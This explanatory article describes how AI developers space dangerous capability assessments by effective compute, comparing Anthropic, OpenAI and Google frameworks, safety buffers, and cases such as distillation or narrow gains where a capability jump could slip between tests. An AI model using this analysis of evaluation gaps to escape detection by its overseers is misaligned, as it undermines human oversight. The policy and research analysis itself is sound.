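# Effective compute and the timing of dangerous capability assessments

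## What dangerous capability assessments are and why they are spaced

A dangerous capability assessment is a set of tests and expert judgements of whether an artificial intelligence model could help cause severe harm, for example by guiding someone through making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer networks. The companies that build the most capable models run these assessments on their own systems, sometimes with outside specialists, and use the results to decide how closely to guard a model and whether to release it. A model's abilities change during and after training, so the results go out of date and the developer has to choose when to assess again. From 2023, several developers tied that choice to effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computation needed to match a model's performance using the training methods of an earlier date.

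### Assessments, thresholds and safety frameworks

The tests vary with the harm in question. For biological weapons, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which researchers compare how far novices get with the model and how far similar novices get without it. Anthropic also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an independent organisation that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models. For the risk that a model might act on its own, the tests are practical tasks. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) listed tasks that a model would have to master to gather resources and survive without human help, and set the warning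 threshold at a 50% success rate over the whole list.

A developer compares such results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which it has said a model needs stronger safeguards. Most thresholds are described in words rather than as test scores. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential. OpenAI has two levels for each kind of harm. "High" covers capabilities that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that open an unprecedented kind of threat.

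Somebody has to judge whether test results show that a model has met a capability threshold, and this can take several rounds. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It decided that the model had met the threshold only after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, explains that this means that with suitable tools and access, Astra can discover unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. A developer can also declare a threshold met before it has a model that meets it. Zinner (2026) reports in a newsletter article, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for the automation of AI research, based on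 the models it expected to build. In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold.

The thresholds form part of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on when it assesses its models and how it responds to the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more did so later. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lawmakers have since built on these voluntary documents in California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

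Anthropic's 2023 policy gives the most explicit steps for a model that nears a threshold. If a test gives a warning and the safeguards for the next level are ready, Anthropic applies them and continues training. If they are not ready, it pauses training and studies how dangerous the model is. If the test was too sensitive, Anthropic writes new tests and amends the policy before resuming. If the model really is close to the threshold, training stays paused until the company has defined the next safety level and put the matching security in place.

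Some of these safeguards restrict what users can do with a model, through filters, monitoring and limits on access. Others protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its filters. A dangerous model can therefore pose a risk before its developer releases it, because thieves may be able to steal the weights. For this reason OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company may store or deploy a model only if its capabilities are sufficiently far from the thresholds or the stronger safeguards are already working.

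Anthropic has since loosened its commitments. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra neared the Critical mark. A developer that has promised less still needs early warning that a model is near a threshold, if only to have its filters and security ready.

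### How a model gains its abilities

A developer builds a large language model in two stages. In the main training run, it sets the size of a neural network, then passes a very large body of text through it and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next fragment of text more accurately. The run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the number of arithmetic operations it takes is the model's training compute. Most of a model's knowledge and general ability develops during this run, but not evenly. Anthropic warned in 2023 that performance "may not scale linearly with compute" in the middle of a run.

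Post-training follows, in which the developer trains the model further on selected examples (fine-tuning), rewards it for good answers or finished tasks (reinforcement learning), and trains it to refuse harmful requests. The model can still become more capable after its weights are final if people give it tools such as web search or code execution, write better prompts for it, or build scaffolding, which is software that lets it work through a long task in many steps. A released model can therefore become more dangerous months after its assessment.

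Such gains can take little extra training. In 2023, Anthropic counted a model as past the next threshold if it already had the dangerous capability or would gain it from extra post-training costing less than 1% of the total training cost. Refusal training did not exempt a model, because Anthropic thought anyone with the weights could almost certainly undo it within the same 1%.

### What an assessment costs

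The simplest test, asking the finished product questions and scoring its answers, tends to understate what a model can do. A model that refuses a question about pathogens gets the same score as one that does not know the answer. Evaluators therefore have to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. They prepare a variant that rarely refuses, and may fine-tune it on the kind of task they want to measure. They also give it tools and scaffolding, and try many prompts. In 2023, Anthropic gave this preparation as its main reason for expecting serious evaluations to be "very time consuming".

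Elicitation also has no natural end, because another week of work can always reveal an ability that earlier work missed. Anthropic conceded that nobody could put a true upper bound on the capabilities of a generative model, and OpenAI, in the framework that METR surveyed, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. Other things equal, a developer that assesses twice as often with the same staff will put half as much work into each assessment.

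A small number of people do much of the work. Anthropic expected that a related test, of whether a model's safeguards hold under attack, would need at least many dozens of hours of deliberate probing in each subject by world-class experts in that particular threat, rather than students or people with general expertise. An uplift trial needs participants as well as experts, and hurrying the participants through the task would change what the trial measures.

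A thorough study can take months. METR spent eleven weeks investigating how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and published its report on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had meanwhile finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one between August and September and one between September and October. An ordinary assessment would probably take less time, because METR was studying a whole company's rate of progress and not a single model. But even if it took half as long, a study of each new model would barely have ended before the next model was ready.

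A developer's next model may be several times as large as its last, and the only model to test in between is the new one, partway through its main training run. Because that model has not yet had its post-training, it may fail tasks that the finished version could do. Anthropic committed to giving unfinished models some fine-tuning and assessing them anyway. It thought it might later set easier tasks to allow for the missing stages or, at higher levels of danger, do the full fine-tuning every time, which would be more accurate but cost much more.

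Developers save effort by testing in steps. Anthropic described running a simple multiple-choice test and going on to the harder and slower stages only if the model scored well. OpenAI likewise pairs automated tests, which it can run at scale, with deeper assessments by experts, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). Automated tests need few enough resources that developers can run them throughout development. A low score can justify postponing the deeper assessments, provided that the automated test would have detected the dangerous ability if the model had it. A high score mostly shows that the deeper assessments are due, and developers must still decide how often to do them.

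### Overshoot, and what to count between assessments

A developer that assesses too seldom risks overshoot, where a model passes a capability threshold before an assessment detects it. In the worst case, the model crosses the threshold just after one assessment, and the crossing goes undetected for the whole interval plus the time the next assessment takes to produce a result. During that time, the developer protects the weights with security designed for a less dangerous model, its staff may already be using the model, and further training may take it well past the threshold.

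In 2023, Anthropic planned for the possibility that a model would overshoot a capability threshold between tests. It designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the level of capability it was worried about, which left a margin for error. If a model still passed the threshold during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and convene its chief executive and head of security to decide whether to delete them. It would then review the incident and change its policy, for example by testing more often. If Anthropic discovered that a model already on sale was more capable than the tests had shown, it would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

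Dangerous capabilities can be detected late even when no test is missed. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. METR reviewed the section on automated research, with access to extensive non-public data, and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was much weaker than a finding that they had crossed it, and the threshold is designed to be reached before models become dangerous. Still, METR published this doubt sixteen weeks after 15 July, and Anthropic had continued training new models in the meantime.

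Assessing too often also has drawbacks. Each assessment is less thorough, for the reasons given above, and can miss a dangerous ability just as a late one can. Some of the specialists who run the tests are also needed to design safeguards, because they understand the threats, so time spent on one task is lost to the other. In 2023 Anthropic expected that greater risks might call for evaluation that was "more frequent and rigorous", but with a fixed staff, more frequent evaluation leaves less time to make each round rigorous.

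A developer can space its assessments by training compute, elapsed time, or measured ability. Ability grows with training compute, and the developer knows how much it has used. Elapsed time needs no measurement and also covers gains from better prompts and tools, but it treats a month of rapid progress the same as a month of slow progress. To use measured ability, the developer runs quick tests continually and starts a full assessment when the scores have risen far enough. This comes closest to what the developer wants to know, but it depends on how well the quick tests stand in for the slow ones. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models lists both time and training compute among the possible trigger points for lighter evaluations, along with others such as the stage of development and the number of users with access.

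Developers first spaced these assessments by effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in method. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to assessing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then chose their own multiples, and Google DeepMind also limited the number of months between assessments.

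## What effective compute means

Effective compute is a model's training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Developers count training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic efficiency is higher when methods and data need less training compute to reach a given performance. If a developer gets the same result with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute therefore estimates how much training compute the same performance would have required with the methods of the reference date.

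Suppose a developer trains Model A with 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assesses it, then trains Model B with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using newer methods that need half as much compute to reach the same loss (a model's prediction error). With A's methods, the developer would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match B's loss, so B has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in A's units. The ratio of B's effective compute to A's, 4, is the compute multiple. Under Anthropic's fourfold interval, B is due for an assessment, although its training compute is only twice A's.

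Choosing an earlier reference date makes both numbers larger but leaves their ratio unchanged, provided newer methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. If the methods of a still earlier year needed three times as much compute as A's, then A would have 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the older units, B would have 12 × 10²⁵, and the ratio would still be 4. But some methods' savings vary with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the harder threshold of 2.5.

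In the example, suppose A's methods save a factor of 3 over the older ones at A's scale but a factor of 5 at B's. In the older units, B then has 20 × 10²⁵ FLOP and A has 3 × 10²⁵, a multiple of 6.7. The models would fall inside Google DeepMind's sixfold interval if the developer measured from A's methods but outside it if the developer measured from the older ones.

For two models trained a few months apart, the difference is probably small. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes made to the transformer since 2017 and found that they saved about the same proportion at every scale, though their largest models had under 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards. A developer would have more reason to worry if it adopted a new network design or kept one reference date for many years. Multiplying the savings from each improvement can also overstate the total gain. The individual savings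 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, including the move away from the LSTM, multiplied to 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9.

### Origins in research on algorithmic efficiency

The idea is older than the safety frameworks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) wanted a measure of algorithmic progress that people outside the field could interpret. They thought test scores were poor for this because equal gains in points can represent different amounts of progress. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy, for instance, is a much bigger step than going from 89% to 94%. So they measured how much compute it took to reach a fixed level of performance.

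Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Their version of AlexNet included the right label in its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images in a standard test. They trained later designs to that score, or got figures from the designers, and calculated the compute by multiplying FLOP per image by the number of images per pass through the data and the number of passes. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that score.

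They then combined this trend with the growth in computation. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold, which together gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in what they called effective training compute. They described this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest. The figure compares the cost of training the models of 2018 with the cost of scaling up the models of 2012 until they performed as well. Scaling up could include more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They also considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer.

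Even with a fixed target, the measured efficiency gain depended on details of training. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Smoothing the learning rate schedules of later models often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with little effect on final performance. These changes are as large as some of the effective compute intervals between assessments that developers later wrote into their policies.

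### The published definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in 2024. Anthropic then rewrote its definition, starting in October 2024. The texts differ in what they measure and how much they explain.

| Policy | Interval | Definition of effective compute | How the developer would track it |
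|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | Roughly the compute it would have taken to train the model without improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques | Growth in capabilities, for example by loss on a test set |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2x | None | Not stated |
| Google, 2024 | 6x | A measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute | Not stated |
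| Anthropic, from October 2024 (wording of May 2025) | 4x | The performance gain of a pretrained model on relevant tasks, expressed as the equivalent increase in the baseline model's training compute | A weighted set of datasets in fields such as coding and science |

Anthropic's 2023 definition is close to the one that Hernandez and Brown used, since both are based on how much compute a model would have needed without later improvements. But the measure Anthropic suggested, a test of loss, does not quite match its definition. Improvements to fine-tuning raise effective compute as Anthropic defined it, because without them the developer would have needed a larger training run. Loss measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, though, and fine-tuning can make a model much more useful for a task without improving those predictions. A developer that tracked only the loss would miss most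 of that gain. The separate three-month limit partly made up for this.

Google defined effective compute as a measure of performance rather than an amount of computation. It combined ingredients including compute, model size and dataset size through scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data or training compute. Model size and dataset size are not really additional to compute, because they largely determine how many operations training takes. Google did not publish its formula, which presumably takes them as inputs and adjusts for better methods.

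Anthropic's later definition depends on tests in the areas where a model might be dangerous. To use it, a developer would first plot how the baseline model's scores rise with training compute. Suppose the baseline scores 40 on a set of coding and science problems, and the trend adds 6 points for each doubling. A new model that scores 52 is two doublings ahead, so it has 4 times the baseline's effective compute, however much compute its training actually used. In the same policy, Anthropic counted one model as having "comparable or greater capabilities" relative to another if it had at least 1x the other's effective compute. Anthropic called the method of measurement an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric.

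The same document also uses the term in a wider sense. To estimate how fast the most capable models had been improving, Anthropic multiplied yearly growth in training compute (4.2x), gains in algorithmic efficiency (2.8x) and gains from post-training enhancements (3x), which makes about 35x a year. The last factor was an informal estimate. The rule for timing assessments excludes it because that rule measures pretrained models, and a separate six-month limit covers later enhancements. Without the last factor, growth is about 12x a year. A fourfold increase takes a little under five months at 35x a year and nearly seven at 12x. Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives an illustration with only two factors, 3x in compute and 3x in algorithmic efficiency, for a 9x "effective scaleup". Two years' progress at that rate would be 81x.

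OpenAI used the term once in its framework and did not define it. It promised evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The announcement was no clearer, since OpenAI promised there to evaluate models at every 2x increase "during training runs", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

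OpenAI's mention of algorithmic breakthroughs can be read in two ways. If effective compute includes better methods, a breakthrough that doubles efficiency already counts as a 2x increase, and OpenAI mentioned breakthroughs separately only for emphasis or to cover those whose effect it could not yet measure. If effective compute means something closer to the operations actually used, breakthroughs have to be mentioned separately to count. Model B in the example above has four times the effective compute of model A on the first reading, well over the 2x limit, but exactly twice as much on the second, which does not exceed it. Elsewhere, the framework gives "a 2x compute efficiency improvement" as an example of something an autonomous AI researcher might discover, so OpenAI clearly had efficiency gains in mind, but it did not connect them to the interval.

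### From effective compute to model size

Google added a rough conversion to its definition: a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. Model size here means the number of weights, also called parameters. The conversion follows from the way training compute adds up. During training, every fragment of text passes through the network, so the number of operations, C, grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, multiplied by the amount of training text, D:

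C ∝ N × D

Developers can choose how to divide extra compute between a larger network and more text. As Gundlach and colleagues relate, Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow equally. D is then proportional to N, and so

C ∝ N², which means N ∝ √C

The square root of 6 is 2.45, close to the top of Google's range. A sixfold increase would therefore take a developer from a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, to one with 245 billion parameters, trained on 2.45 trillion tokens. By the same rule, Anthropic's 4x means a model twice the size, and OpenAI's 2x means one about 41% larger.

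Google did not explain the lower end of its range, but a developer could reach it in at least two ways. It could increase the text faster than the network, for example by doubling the parameters and tripling the text. Or it could double both, which takes four times the compute, and get the remaining factor of 1.5 from better methods. Scaling both by 2.45 would account for the whole sixfold increase through physical operations alone, with no gain in efficiency. Since Google counted algorithmic progress in effective compute, one would normally expect a smaller increase in model size.

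The conversion also depends on the recipe. An earlier recipe, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, put less of the extra compute into data, so a developer that followed it would have multiplied the size of its model by more than 2.45. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from the older recipe to equal growth in model size and data accounted for a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2023, assuming that developers had followed the older one. Such a gain would raise effective compute even if the developer used the same number of operations. Google cautioned that effective compute and model size were not directly related, and the conversion is best read as an indication of scale.

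### Similar quantities that measure something else

Laws that use compute to decide which models to regulate generally count physical operations. Under the EU AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as Model A's, its model has an effective compute of 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in A's units but stays below the threshold. As methods improve, a fixed legal threshold therefore corresponds to a higher level of ability each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022. If efficiency improves about threefold a year, training an equivalent model two years later would take about 1,000.

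The same paper separates algorithmic efficiency from the price-performance of hardware, which is the number of operations a dollar buys. Better price-performance raises a developer's effective compute only by letting it run more training operations for the same money. It does not change how much performance each operation yields.

Effective compute, as the frameworks use it, also leaves out inference compute, which is the compute used to run a finished model. Hernandez and Brown left it out too, because they were more interested in what systems people could produce than in what it cost to run them. A model that works through a problem at length may solve tasks that it fails when it answers at once. Its dangerous abilities can therefore grow as users run it for longer, even though its effective compute stays the same.

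A capability index combines scores on many tests into one number. It is closer to the performance-based definitions but uses a different scale. To convert a rise from 140 to 150 points into a compute multiple, a developer must first work out how much extra training compute usually brings ten more points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tracks algorithmic progress in two ways: by the fall in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, and by the rise in capability at a given amount of training compute. Effective compute corresponds to the first. For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, so the two models had about the same effective compute. If one company had made both and had already assessed Grok 4, neither a rule based on effective compute nor one based on FLOP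 would have required an assessment of GPT-5.

### Hard cases

Effective compute is hard to calculate by adding up operations when a model is distilled, meaning that a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a developer has assessed a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and then uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to distil a small model that performs almost as well. The small model took fifty times less training compute, but if effective compute measures performance, the two models have about the same amount, and the multiple is close to 1. This seems right, because the developer has already assessed a model with much the same abilities.

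A developer that counted only the operations spent on the small model, and adjusted only for ordinary improvements in method, would greatly underestimate the small model's effective compute, because it would leave out the compute that went into the large model that produced the training examples. If another company made the large model, or the developer never assessed it, this error could hide a real jump in capability. Converting to model size would not help either, because distillation is meant to keep the model small.

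When a model improves in only one field, its effective compute depends on which tests are used and how the results are combined. Suppose a new model's coding improves by the equivalent of an 8x increase in compute, and nothing else improves. Code is only part of most general collections of text, so the model's overall loss might hardly change, and a developer following Anthropic's 2023 suggestion could conclude that no assessment was due. The later definition improves on this by using datasets relevant to dangerous capabilities, but the result still depends on how the developer combines them. If coding and science have equal weight, the average of 8 and 1 is 4.5, which is enough to require an assessment at 4x. Averaging the number of doublings instead gives one and a half doublings, or about 2.8x, which is not enough. Anthropic did not specify the weights or the method of averaging.

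A separate multiple for each kind of harm would avoid the problem, although it would probably trigger assessments more often. OpenAI's 2023 commitments similarly took effect when any one risk category became more severe, because capabilities in different fields do not necessarily improve at the same rate. If the coding gain came from reinforcement learning after the main training run, Anthropic's later definition of effective compute would exclude it, and an assessment would depend on the six-month limit.

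Researchers disagree about whether better data counts toward effective compute. The definition used here counts both methods and data, so if a developer trains two models with the same number of operations but selects the text for the second more carefully and gets a lower loss, the second has more effective compute. Hernandez and Brown listed data as a separate cause of progress, next to algorithms and compute. Gundlach and colleagues left data selection out of their total because they thought the published estimate, a gain of up to 3x, was highly uncertain. Google's definition mentions the size of the dataset but not its quality. A threefold gain from data alone would exceed OpenAI's interval, but not Anthropic's or Google's.

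Training data can also change dangerous abilities without changing general performance. If a developer replaced a large amount of the training text with virology, the model's average loss might stay the same while its knowledge of pathogens improved greatly. Filtering out virology would reduce that knowledge. Measuring loss on scientific text would detect more of these changes than measuring it on general text, but a broad set of science questions could still miss a change confined to one subfield.

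The definition is weakest where the older methods could not have produced the new ability with any realistic amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown thought that simply scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play video games, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They warned that such comparisons can produce an astronomical number without much meaning, and advised looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead. The exact number matters little for deciding whether to assess a model, since 50x and 1,000x are both far past any of the intervals. It matters more for judging how far the model has overshot, because a developer needs to know the multiple between two models to work out how much of its safety buffer is left.

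## The first interval clauses and their safety buffers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set a testing interval in their first framework. The protection an interval gives depends on the safety buffer, the distance between the test result that raises an alarm and the capability threshold itself. A developer that tests infrequently needs an early alarm, because its model may gain a lot of capability before the next test. Anthropic and Google gave both the interval and the buffer as multiples of effective compute, so readers can check whether each buffer covers its interval.

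### How firmly each developer committed itself

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. In September 2023 it placed its current models at level 2 and tested them for signs of level 3. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of surviving without human help. Anthropic wrote that it would test for the next level's capabilities every three months and "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training".

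The mid-training wording matters when a developer greatly increases effective compute from one model to the next. Suppose the last model assessed had 10 units of effective compute and the next will have 100. Anthropic would have to assess the unfinished model at 40 units. The next assessment would be due at 160 units, which this run never reaches, so the compute rule alone would not require an assessment of the finished model. The three-month limit probably would.

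Anthropic could change these rules only by first amending the policy, which required its board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies. It also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise it seems to have taken "will" literally. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic listed a round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month limit as a failure to meet the policy in full.

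In December 2023, OpenAI's main promise was to evaluate as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change. OpenAI added that this "would include" any increase in effective compute above 2x and any major algorithmic breakthrough. The 2x figure is both an example of this promise and a minimum, since OpenAI could not let effective compute more than double without testing and still claim to have kept its word. OpenAI could judge for itself whether a 1.5x increase was non-trivial. The announcement, as thezvi quotes it, has "will evaluate" instead of "would include", which reads more like a fixed schedule.

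Google's wording was the most cautious. In May 2024 it wrote that it was "aiming to evaluate" its models every 6x in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. It described the framework as exploratory and hoped to have it working by early 2025. Because the interval was only an aim, if a model's effective compute had grown eightfold between assessments in the summer of 2024, Google would have missed its target without breaking a commitment.

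Anthropic committed to a testing interval but only "aimed" to make its buffer 6x. Google said it "will design" its tests to leave an adequate buffer, but its interval was only a goal. Both the interval and the buffer are necessary. If Google's alarm is set 6x below the threshold but the next assessment comes after a 10x increase in effective compute, a model can pass the threshold unnoticed. The same can happen if Anthropic tests every 4x as planned but its alarm is actually only 3x below the threshold.

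### Working out the margin

Suppose a model reaches a capability threshold at 600 units of effective compute. With a 6x buffer, the alarm goes off at 100 units. The worst case is a model that the developer tests at 99 units, just before the alarm would have sounded. The developer carries on, and the next assessment falls due one full interval later. The margin that remains at that point is

margin = buffer ÷ interval

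A margin above 1 means that the developer starts its next assessment before the model reaches the threshold, and a margin below 1 means that the assessment starts after the model has passed it.

| Framework | Interval | Buffer | Last assessment without an alarm | Next assessment due | Position at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 6x (aim) | 99 units | 396 units | 1.5x below the threshold |
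| Google, 2024 | 6x (aim) | At least 6x | 99 units | 594 units | 1% below the threshold |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2x | None stated; here the alarm sits at the threshold | 599 units | About 1,200 units | 2x above the threshold |

Anthropic deliberately made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during the tests. In a training run that uses chips at a constant rate, a model that reaches 396 units on day 60 will reach 600 on day 91, so the evaluators have about a month to produce a result. If they take six weeks, the model will pass the threshold before they finish, unless the company pauses training. The calculation assumes that ability rises steadily with compute during a run, and Anthropic warned that it might not.

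Google's evaluators would have no such month, because in the same training run the model would reach 594 units on day 90 and pass the threshold a day later. Google's wording does allow for a larger buffer, because it planned to use tests it was confident a model would pass (that is, set off the alarm) "before the model is 6x in effective compute" away from the threshold. To be confident of that, a cautious designer would place the alarm somewhat earlier than 6x. But Google did not state any extra allowance for the time the tests take.

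Most models will not land in the worst position. If the alarm point is equally likely to fall anywhere within an interval, measured in doublings, the assessment that raises the alarm comes between 100 and 600 units under Google's figures, with a midpoint of about 245 and a typical margin of 2.4x. Under Anthropic's, it comes between 100 and 400 units, with a midpoint of 200 and a typical margin of 3x. The companies differ more in the bad cases. Google would have less than 1.5x left in a little over a fifth of cases, while Anthropic would always have at least 1.5x, provided that both had placed their alarms correctly.

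OpenAI gave no buffer, so the last row of the table shows only what would happen if its tests triggered exactly at the threshold. To match Anthropic's 1.5x margin with a 2x interval, OpenAI would need an alarm 3x below the threshold, at 200 units. Instead, it relied on forecasts. It promised to harden its security and hold back deployment for models that reached "or are forecasted to reach" a high level of risk. If it forecast critical risk, it would stop development until it had sufficient protections.

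One of OpenAI's hypothetical scenarios shows how a forecast could work as a buffer. In it, OpenAI's staff discover a much better prompting technique, update their estimates, and project that a model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, when it finishes training. OpenAI then halts that model's development until it has protections that bring the risk down. If effective compute grows about 12x a year, as Anthropic's later estimates imply, six months of growth is a buffer of about 3.5x. Dividing that by a 2x interval gives a margin of 1.7x, slightly larger than Anthropic's.

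However, six months was a detail of the scenario, not a required lead time. A forecast made one month ahead would give a buffer of only 1.2x, and a threshold that nobody forecast would have no buffer. OpenAI's four risk levels did provide an early signal, since a model rated medium is presumably on its way to high. But OpenAI did not estimate how much effective compute separates the levels, so its staff cannot tell from a rating how soon to expect the next level. Anthropic also promised to forecast a model's capabilities before each training run, but only to inform its executives and board, and the forecasts did not trigger anything.

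Gains after the main training run also use up the buffer. If post-training enhancements are equivalent to tripling compute each year, as Anthropic informally estimated, they add about 1.3x in three months. A model could grow by the full interval in a single large run and then gain three months of enhancements before the next assessment. Anthropic's model would then be at the equivalent of about 520 units, still below 600, while Google's would be at about 780, well past the threshold. Google's buffer covered 6x in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning, and Google did not say what would cover both at once.

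Anthropic wrote that the greater risks at higher safety levels "may warrant" tighter rules, such as evaluating at every 2x or keeping a more conservative buffer, but it did not commit to either. Both would increase the margin. With a 2x interval and a 6x buffer, the worst-case margin is 3x, but the company runs twice as many assessments. With a 4x interval and a 12x buffer, the margin is also 3x and the number of assessments stays the same, but the alarm goes off at 50 units instead of 100. If effective compute grows 12x a year, that is a little over three months earlier, and if the safeguards are not ready, training stops that much earlier too.

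Anthropic also considered a test too sensitive, and could replace it, if the test created a buffer greater than 6x. The 6x buffer was therefore both a target and a limit. The limit keeps an oversensitive test from blocking training for months, but it also gives a developer under commercial pressure a reason to conclude that its tests are oversensitive.

### After a threshold has been passed

Anthropic's plan for a model that overshot during training could end in deleting the weights. Its plan for a model already on sale that turned out to be able to pass the tests was milder, because such a model could still be up to 6x below the threshold. Anthropic therefore expected that in most such cases it would not have to withdraw the product. It would rush out extra safeguards only if its review of existing uses found an emergency, and then only the minimum needed to keep serving existing customers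 responsibly.

This plan depends heavily on the size of the buffer. If the buffer were actually 2x, a model that had set off the alarm without anyone noticing could easily be past the threshold, and continuing to serve existing customers would be much riskier.

If a model set off the alarm before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause further development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests, so that the model did not reach the threshold without the right security. Google did not describe what it would do with a model that had already passed a threshold unprotected. OpenAI's rules applied both to models that had reached a risk level and to models only forecast to reach it, so they covered overshoot without a separate procedure. OpenAI also planned emergency drills at least once a year and a fast track for decisions about risks that developed suddenly.

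### Whether anyone could measure a sixfold buffer

To place an alarm 6x below a threshold, a developer has to predict how a model it has not yet trained would score. The developer measures how scores have risen with effective compute, decides which score would correspond to the dangerous ability, and subtracts the rise expected over a 6x increase, which is about 2.6 doublings. If scores have risen by 10 points per doubling and the developer believes that 80 points marks the threshold, it would set the alarm at 54 points.

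If scores started to rise by 20 points per doubling above 54 points, the remaining 26 points would take only 1.3 doublings, and the real buffer would be about 2.5x. With a 4x interval, a model that scored 53 at one assessment would be about 1.5x past the threshold at the next, even though the developer had tested on schedule. The 80-point threshold is also uncertain, because most thresholds are not stated as test scores.

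Anthropic ran into this problem in the first year. When it published the second version of its policy in October 2024, it reported that its evaluations in one area of risk "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought that this posed minimal risk for the time being, because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

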